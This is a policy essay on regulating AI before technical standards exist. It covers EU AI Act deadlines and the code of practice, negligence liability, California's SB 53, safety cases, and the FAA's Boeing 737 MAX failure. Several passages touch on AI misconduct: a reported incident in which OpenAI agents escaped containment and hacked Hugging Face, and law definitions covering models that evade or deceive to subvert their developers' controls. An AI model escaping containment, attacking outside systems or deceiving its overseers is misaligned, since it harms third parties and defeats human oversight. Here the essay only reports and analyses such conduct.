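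The fixed dates are also the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the link to standards could only have made the duties apply earlier. For Annex III systems, an earlier start would have required the Commission to confirm before June 2027 that support was available. Legislators gave up that possibility to set a date that companies could plan around.

Industry was divided over that exchange. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place. Without a final date, that rule would let slow standards bodies postpone the law indefinitely.

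The amendment takes machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties and obliges the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity under that law.

Postponement also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that is already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that selling a single unit exempts later units of the same type and model. If the hiring company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged software without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

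The exemption may not last long for software that changes often. But it gives a company a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the product fairer or more accurate.

### Objections from both sides

In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis of the amendment, nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, object that people will go longer without safeguards such as human oversight and risk management. Organisations already use AI in workplaces, health care, policing and the justice system. A Commission official had defended the proposal, insisting that "simplification is not deregulation" (Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027*, 2025). That is a fair description of the requirements, most of which survived, but it is less convincing for someone who is turned down for a job in early 2027 because of an untested system.

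Nobody knows how much harm the delay will cause. An impact assessment was the natural place to weigh that harm against the savings for business, but the Commission did not carry one out. It could have proposed fixed dates, as the Council and Parliament later did, or a shorter delay combined with common specifications, although it called the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing.

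The groups also worry about the precedent. If the EU reopens a law before it applies, powerful companies can treat that period as a second chance to weaken it. A related problem is that companies help to write the standards. A company that benefits from a later start has less reason to hurry its experts or compromise on a disputed clause if it expects the law to wait. This can slow the work even if nobody stalls deliberately. Fixed dates reduce the problem only if companies believe that legislators won't move them again.

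In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the delay, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed the deadline without fixing the Act's design. One standard is supposed to work in fields as different as health care, law enforcement and education, and she thinks that a text suited to one field may be nearly meaningless in another. There are also too few assessors qualified under both the AI Act and the product laws. She warns that a company that lacked a standard in August 2026 may still lack one at the new deadline.

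Part of this criticism has been addressed since her essay appeared in September. The first harmonised standard took legal effect in October, so companies now have an official way to meet the quality management requirements, though they still have none for accuracy. Raposo praises one part of the amendment, the ban on "nudification" systems, because legislators identified a specific problem and fixed it. They did this without a technical standard, but a ban is easier to write than a rule on how accurate a lawful product must be.

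Raposo would redesign the duties, while the civil society groups would have enforced them sooner. Both criticisms suggest that a delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to finish the missing work.

Waiting is harder to defend when a model gains a capability nobody foresaw, because there may be no request for a standard, no committee and no draft. The duties the EU postponed covered uses it had already listed, and standards bodies were working on subjects the Commission had given them. The July amendment creates a category of outside assessor for "emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. But none of the ten areas in the Commission's original request for standards is specific to agents, so a regulator that decided to wait for a standard on them would first have to get someone to start writing it.

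### Standards bodies and fundamental rights

Waiting for standards also gives standards bodies more influence over what the law means in practice. This is fairly uncontroversial when they are deciding how strong a lift cable must be. But the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety, and a committee of technical experts has no obvious authority to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

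Suppose the hiring software shortlists 30 percent of qualified men and 26 percent of equally qualified women. A standard can specify how to calculate those figures and how many applicants to include. If it also allows a gap of up to five percentage points, the committee has answered a question about discrimination, and an authority that disagrees has to overcome the presumption of conformity. If the standard leaves the acceptable gap open, the committee avoids answering that question, but the company that waited for the standard still doesn't know whether its software is good enough.

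Who sits on the committees matters for the same reason. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* encourages a balance of interests in standard-setting, including those of small firms, consumer organisations and social groups. In January 2025 the Commission met an organisation that had questions about the range of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC. The organisation later complained to the European Ombudsman.

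AlgorithmWatch and its partners doubt that product safety methods suit these harms at all. They point to AI in machinery, which can set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor employees. A factory system could pass every physical safety test and still leave workers unable to challenge its decisions.

Defenders of the European system can reply that legislators are poorly placed to write measurement methods, and that the Commission reviews every standard before citing it. If a standard neglects fundamental rights, the Commission can refuse to cite it and, under Article 41, write a common specification instead. Refusal is a real safeguard, but a replacement is less dependable because the Commission has already said it generally lacks the time and resources to write common specifications, and one on discrimination would be among the hardest.

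### Negligence law as a stopgap

While a regulator waits for standards, companies must still follow data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination laws, and people can sue for damage. Some researchers argue that these existing laws can serve some of the purposes of a standard, especially in the United States.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. To win a negligence case, the injured person generally must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Courts often look to an industry's customs and standards to decide what was reasonable, so a court could ask whether an AI developer followed NIST's voluntary risk management framework.

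Courts can also demand more than the industry does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. This half of the argument is more useful for novel capabilities, because a developer could be negligent for skipping an obvious test even if no standard mentioned it and no competitor ran it.

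American courts sometimes make the comparison with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $200,000 test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50 million loss, it saves an expected $500,000, and a developer that skips it looks careless. With a novel capability, though, nobody may know whether the probability is 1 percent or one in a million. Each side would hire experts to argue about it, and the jury would already know that the harm had happened.

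The tugboat case also shows why negligence law gives developers less certainty than a European standard does. The tugboat's owner lost despite doing what other owners did. Following the NIST framework would help a developer in court, but it would not create a presumption that the developer had acted reasonably. The framework is also general. It includes measuring risks but doesn't specify which test would reveal a dangerous new ability.

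A lawsuit comes after the damage, but the prospect of one can change behaviour earlier. Kierans and colleagues draw on research into nuclear power, where insurers, credit rating agencies and courts consider how well an operator manages risk, and good records can reduce the operator's exposure to liability. AI insurers could similarly charge careless developers more, but they would need enough information to tell which developers were careless, and a new capability has no claims history.

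Proving the cause is another obstacle. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her. If she finds out, she has to show that a fault in the software lowered her ranking and that the lower ranking was why she was rejected, but the company holds most of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their safety decisions, which would help claimants prove the fault. They would also make developers liable for some misuse by others, just as nuclear operators are liable when poor security lets a third party cause harm. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

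Even a plaintiff who wins can collect only what the defendant can pay. A start-up with few assets has little to lose from a large judgment, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed the resources of even the biggest developer. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, which helps to compensate victims quickly but does not reduce the harm an accident causes.

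Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and certified developers would get a cap on their liability. That could persuade companies to adopt good practices without a legal order. But the body would need certification criteria, and somebody would still have to write them for a new capability.

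## Setting broad duties and letting developers show how they meet them

Legislators can put off writing such criteria by stating the result they want and leaving the method to each developer, as the FAA did with its 1984 rule on escape-path marking. A similar AI law might require developers to keep the risk from their models at an acceptable level and to show the regulator how they do it.

A broad duty can bind developers immediately and applies to capabilities nobody has thought of yet. But the regulator has to tell good methods of meeting it from bad ones without a published test.

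### Why start with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with high-level principles for frontier models and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require models to be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to follow a particular protocol when testing for dangerous capabilities. Most requirements fall somewhere in between, and one law can mix them. Schuett and colleagues think governments could already specify what kinds of information developers must report, but not yet which capabilities trigger extra safeguards, because experts disagreed about which safeguards would be enough.

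Proponents of broad duties argue that a regulator can't write a good specific rule without knowing which behaviour reduces the risk, and little is known about that so far. If the regulator prescribes a test that misses a dangerous capability, companies pay for the test and everyone feels safer than they are. Under a broad duty, developers find the method themselves. They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can study their own models without restriction. A broad duty also rewards invention, since a company that finds a better safeguard can adopt it without waiting for the rule to be amended.

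Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push companies to spend too little on safety, so they pair the principles with close oversight. Regulators would need the power to demand information and correct bad practices, independent evaluators would test the models, and governments would have to hire experts urgently. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by an Oxford research centre, recommends a similar arrangement with independent evaluators, who would have the same kind of access as employees and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

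Schuett and colleagues would favor rules more if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could describe them, if outsiders such as universities could develop new measures as well as the companies do, and if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they judged that these conditions were not met. They also assume that frontier developers can tolerate uncertainty because they are few and very rich. A company that sells hiring software may be one of many and not rich, so the argument does not transfer easily to the high-risk systems whose duties the EU postponed. Schuett and colleagues would put most AI systems under a lighter regime.

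Regulators in other industries have moved both towards principles and away from them. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But those regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles before the 2008 banking crisis. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

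### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act already sets broad duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 53 sets lighter duties for all providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

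Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", few of which existed when the Act became law. It doesn't specify which evaluations to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 fills the gap with codes of practice, which industry and other experts write with help from the Commission's AI Office. A provider can rely on a code to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears, although the code does not bring the presumption of conformity. A provider that prefers another method has to convince the Commission that the method is adequate.

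The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission says that two of the chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover Article 53, and the third covers Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the third chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Independent experts led the drafting of that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Markus Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs, and he and Schuett had argued for principles a year earlier.

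Under the chapter, a provider first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will manage risk throughout a model's life. The provider then identifies each model's systemic risks, which must include four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks that the model's abilities might create, so the code can cover some new capabilities.

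The provider then analyzes the risk. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The provider tests it, works out how an attacker might use it, and estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm. It compares the result with the risk tiers in its framework, one of which might cover models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

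The provider reports its reasoning to the AI Office when it releases the model, normally with evidence from independent evaluators. Afterwards it must monitor the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health.

This is a demanding process, but the provider writes the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. The code requires measurable tiers and a margin of safety but does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. Two companies could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions about releasing it, and both comply. The AI Office could object to the laxer company's tiers, but it would have to argue from first principles, much as a national authority would with the hiring company's 91 percent.

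More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet Articles 53 and 55, but it has to show compliance another way.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over new models in August 2026 and gains them over older models a year later, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Four months is too short to show whether the Office can use those powers to correct a framework whose standards are too low.

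### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it imposes the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

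The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. Another subject is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a new standard can affect frameworks without an amendment to the law. With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

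SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, avoid materially false statements about it, and do what they said they would do. It doesn't require them to keep the risk low. The principle Schuett and colleagues proposed would go further by holding developers responsible for the level of risk as well as the accuracy of their account.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's SB 53 as a way of collecting evidence. Legislators may entrench a bad policy if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can use what it learns to write better rules. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to decide basic matters, including how detailed a framework must be.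 Two companies may both believe they comply even if one publishes three vague pages and the other publishes fifty precise ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern but requires faster incident reports. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had already opened registration for developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with an Illinois law that also requires independent audits.

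| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
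| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million in the EU. Under California's SB 53, it would pay at most $1 million per violation, or about half an hour's revenue. A single fine of that size is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a model, so SB 53 depends much more on bad publicity and the prospect of further lawsuits.

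Because the laws overlap, a developer can address several of them with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU code, and uses "systemic" risk to mean the risks that either law covers. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. This approach avoids duplicated work, but it also leaves the company's own categories at the centre of its compliance in two jurisdictions.

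SB 53's reporting duty has already failed to cover an incident that alarmed California. OpenAI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The statute's definition helps explain this conclusion, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

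California nevertheless demanded information from OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A court will have to consider what adequate safeguards would have been, with no technical standard to consult.

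### Developers who set their own bar

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting each other's practices. The companies generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and named no capability that would make them pause development.

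These scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues chose the criteria and companies have since revised their frameworks. A low score also shows a gap in a document, which may or may not reflect a gap in practice.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct against eight promises that companies had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero, which is a good argument for giving a regulator confidential access. The promises had no legal force, whereas SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

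A developer can still change the framework. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would publicly announce any relaxation. The provision is understandable, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But it also lets the least careful developer influence the standards other developers set for themselves.

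Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need the state's approval, so a developer could apply a weaker safeguard for up to a month before the public learned of it. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees updated frameworks and can question them, which gives it a better chance of resisting a revision that merely suits the company.

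### Safety cases

While a framework describes what a developer does in general, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its particular platform is safe, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

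A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that manages a company's accounts. The main claim is that no customer will lose more than $10,000 a month to unauthorised payments. One smaller claim is that the agent cannot send more than $1,000 without a person's approval. As evidence, the developer shows that the bank's software enforces the limit independently of the model, and that testers tried 3,000 times to get a larger payment through and failed every time.

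The evidence may be accurate, but the argument fails because the agent could make eleven payments of $999, totaling $10,989. A reviewer can find this flaw by reading the argument, and the developer can fix it with a monthly cap. A checklist that required only a payment limit would not have revealed the flaw.

Testing has a statistical limit too. If testers see no failures in 3,000 independent attempts, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That could still mean up to about 1,000 failures in a million attempts by customers. This bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a new capability can make them less representative. If the agent learned to persuade an employee to approve a payment, the developer's 3,000 tests of the bank's software would provide no evidence about that risk.

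A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the loss. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and treated the document as paperwork to confirm that belief. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

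OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 during a pause in the company's most advanced training, proposes extending the idea to an earlier stage. Developers would produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour found in aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

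By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for each stage. Researchers keep models in closed test environments, the company then tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour during internal use, and it adds further safeguards against misuse for public release. The stages are sensible because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, so the process lacks what makes an offshore safety case effective, which is that an independent body can reject it.

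Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that outside reviewers would solve the problem. He considers a system in which a company must convince third-party auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and halt development if it can't. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on judgments without a principled basis while the company and its investors pressed them to approve, and dangerous models might go ahead with their approval. He adds that checks at deployment come late, because thieves could steal a company's research methods before it had built a dangerous model.

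OpenAI's plan for safety cases during training would address part of the complaint about timing. The complaint about missing knowledge is more serious, but it also applies to special conditions, because a regulator that doesn't know what would make a model safe can't write a good one for it. A safety case at least puts the burden of that ignorance on the developer, who doesn't get permission if nobody can construct a convincing argument. This works only if somebody outside the company has the power to refuse permission and is willing to use it against a popular product.

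### What happened when the FAA loosened its rules

The FAA has tried broad duties for small aeroplanes, which Part 23 of its regulations covers. In 2013, Congress told the agency to streamline approvals for these aircraft, which led it to switch to performance goals in December 2016. It began reviewing applications under the new regulations in 2017.

The rule on stalling, in which the wings lose lift, illustrates the change. The old regulation required the stall warning to begin at least 5 knots above the stalling speed. The new one requires a clear and distinctive warning with "sufficient margin to prevent inadvertent stalling". A manufacturer with a better kind of warning no longer has to meet a number chosen for older designs.

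The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this was going in *Aviation Certification* (2020). It interviewed staff in the four of the FAA's eight certification offices that had handled most of the projects under the new regulations. Many of the staff didn't know how much detail to demand from applicants. Industry standards did not always match individual regulations, and the training had been too general to help. Some staff believed the lack of guidance had caused delays and possibly inconsistent decisions. Several manufacturers' representatives thought FAA staff were uncomfortable with the new approach.

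The FAA couldn't tell whether the change had worked. It had aimed to improve safety, cut costs and encourage new technology, but it had no way to measure progress on these aims and no plan to develop one. Officials said nobody had directed them to. The branch responsible for the new regulations could not list every project that used them without contacting staff across the agency. Officials and some manufacturers expected safety to improve. GAO did not find that safety had got worse, but it found that the FAA would struggle to tell whether it had improved or declined.

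The agency has since fixed much of this. In March 2022 it accepted an updated standard and published a table linking each regulation to the relevant industry standards. Three months later, five and a half years after adopting the regulations, it issued a guide to reviewing manufacturers' proposed methods. By 2024 it had also assessed its staffing and could identify projects under the new rules. In May 2025 it was still working on GAO's recommendation to clarify when staff should write an issue paper.

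This record weakens one assumption behind starting with principles, which is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can specify them. Schuett and colleagues consider judging significantly easier. FAA engineers still found it hard, even with decades of experience with small aeroplanes, old rules to compare new methods with, and a standards body working alongside them. An engineer unsure whether a 4-knot margin was "sufficient" could start by comparing it with the old 5-knot rule, but an AI regulator reviewing a company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability has no earlier number to compare it with.

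The FAA's experience also supports Schuett and colleagues' call for early investment in staff. Its difficulties came largely from poor guidance and eased once the agency had better guidance. Even without a technical standard, an AI regulator could publish examples of strong and weak frameworks before the first deadline and record from the start how many incidents and delays occur under the new duties.

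### Turning practice into rules

The case for starting with principles assumes that somebody will eventually make them more specific. In California, this would normally take another law. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general write rules, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. These recommendations can address which developers the law covers, but not what a good framework must contain.

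SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics thought the shutdown requirement was technically unworkable and threatened developers who publish their models openly. After the Hugging Face incident, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the attorney general and a state senator have now proposed a tougher law with "speed limits" on AI development.

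The EU has an easier route because the AI Office can revise the code of practice without amending the AI Act. The office plans to review the code at least every two years. Signatories could then agree on common risk tiers where their separate tiers have converged, and a harmonised standard could later take over.

Britain is trying to develop shared practice before deciding what to require. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan for the institute, which is the government's testing body, to work with developers on methods that could later inform formal standards. The institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements. Developers may therefore be more candid with it, but they can also decline to adopt the resulting practice until a legislature or regulator makes it binding.

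## Whether regulators notice that a capability is new

Somebody has to recognise that a product does something new before a regulator can write a special condition, ask for a standard or question a safety case. The FAA could have written a special condition for an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, but it never treated the function as novel. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing everyone on board.

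### How MCAS grew

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The new engines were larger and sat farther forward. In some steep, fast turns they made the nose too easy to raise, so the pilot's control column felt lighter when the regulations required it to feel heavier. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail.

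At first MCAS worked only in hard turns at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights began in January 2016 and showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. To deal with this, Boeing extended MCAS in March to work at low speed and outside hard turns. A stabiliser has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

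In both crashes, MCAS responded to a false reading. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that MCAS took data from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed again.

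Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). All 157 people on board died. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the sensor connected to MCAS had shown the nose pointing up at roughly 75 degrees, while the other sensor showed a normal climb.

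### Why MCAS got no special scrutiny

Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, and its engineers did not consider the 737 version "new or novel" (Bellamy 2019). That was defensible for the name and the general idea, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) rejected it. The review team, which included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed MCAS out to the FAA's technical staff. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to balance an aircraft so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS used it to change how the column felt, a use the regulations had not been written for.

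Boeing also had commercial reasons to present MCAS as familiar. The House transportation committee's staff report of September 2020 cites minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

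The FAA knew something about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's information was scattered across many documents and went to separate groups within the agency. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. Other safety analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design, and by then the agency had delegated review of key MCAS documents to Boeing's own staff.

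The FAA group that decides what training pilots need was also poorly informed. Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots with the agency's agreement. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of those pilots of fraud.

The FAA's rules for modified aircraft left another gap. They require a manufacturer to reassess the parts it changes and any parts affected by the change. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they fell outside this reassessment even though a faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to move the tail. The review team recommended that the FAA also examine anything that can affect a changed part.

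Because nobody had marked MCAS for extra attention, nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with its failures. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind those reaction times. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

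The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser but had not set off the other warnings that a failed sensor would trigger. A real crew would have had to interpret several alarms while the nose was dropping. Senate committee staff concluded in a 2020 report that Boeing officials had improperly coached test pilots when the FAA retested pilots' reaction times after the crashes.

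The review team believed that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had known the details of MCAS. The analysis for that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the column. The team was judging in hindsight, but an issue paper would at least have required Boeing and the FAA to discuss MCAS as a single system.

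### A warning between the crashes

The FAA began reviewing the MAX's service history within days of the Lion Air crash. In a risk analysis completed in late November 2018, it estimated 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, nearly 27 times the acceptable limit of 0.1. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet without a software fix.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for countering repeated nose-down movements. It judged that this procedure, which relied on pilots responding correctly, would control the risk until July 2019 while Boeing changed the software. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March. According to an Inspector General's audit that Elias summarises, the FAA had not received the full details of how MCAS worked until January, almost two years after it approved the aircraft.

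### Section 105 and repeated reviews

Congress responded to the failure to notice MCAS with section 105 of the US *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which sets two disclosure requirements that would both have covered MCAS. Manufacturers of large aircraft must give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can control the aircraft or change its flight path or speed without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any handling problem that would violate the regulations if software did not correct it.

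The duty to disclose depends on what a system does, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by deciding that the system isn't new. The manufacturer must also report later changes that would materially alter what it has told the FAA. The FAA must set several milestones during certification at which it considers whether a changed system has become "novel or unusual", which would allow a special condition. A reviewer might reasonably have passed MCAS in 2014, but a review after March 2016 would have considered the more powerful version.

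Section 105 of the Act also requires pilots' manuals to describe these systems. Section 106 limits the FAA's power to leave critical checks to manufacturers.

The milestones will work only if FAA engineers can find the important change among everything else they receive. The 737 MAX project produced many long documents, and more disclosure could make such changes even harder to find. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's suggestion that the FAA refuse descriptions of a function that are scattered across several documents would be a useful supplement to the milestones.

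### Computing power as a trigger

An AI regulator also needs a trigger for looking more closely at a model, and the simplest is the amount of computing power used to train it. The approval scheme in Salvador's *Certified Safe* covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Regulators can use this threshold to identify very large projects before training begins, while they still have time to prepare, because developers can estimate the figure in advance and spending on that scale is hard to hide.

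A compute threshold only determines which models a regulator examines. The FAA spent almost five years certifying the 737 MAX and still missed the significance of one of its functions. A regulator could likewise review a model above the threshold for months without identifying its most important new ability.

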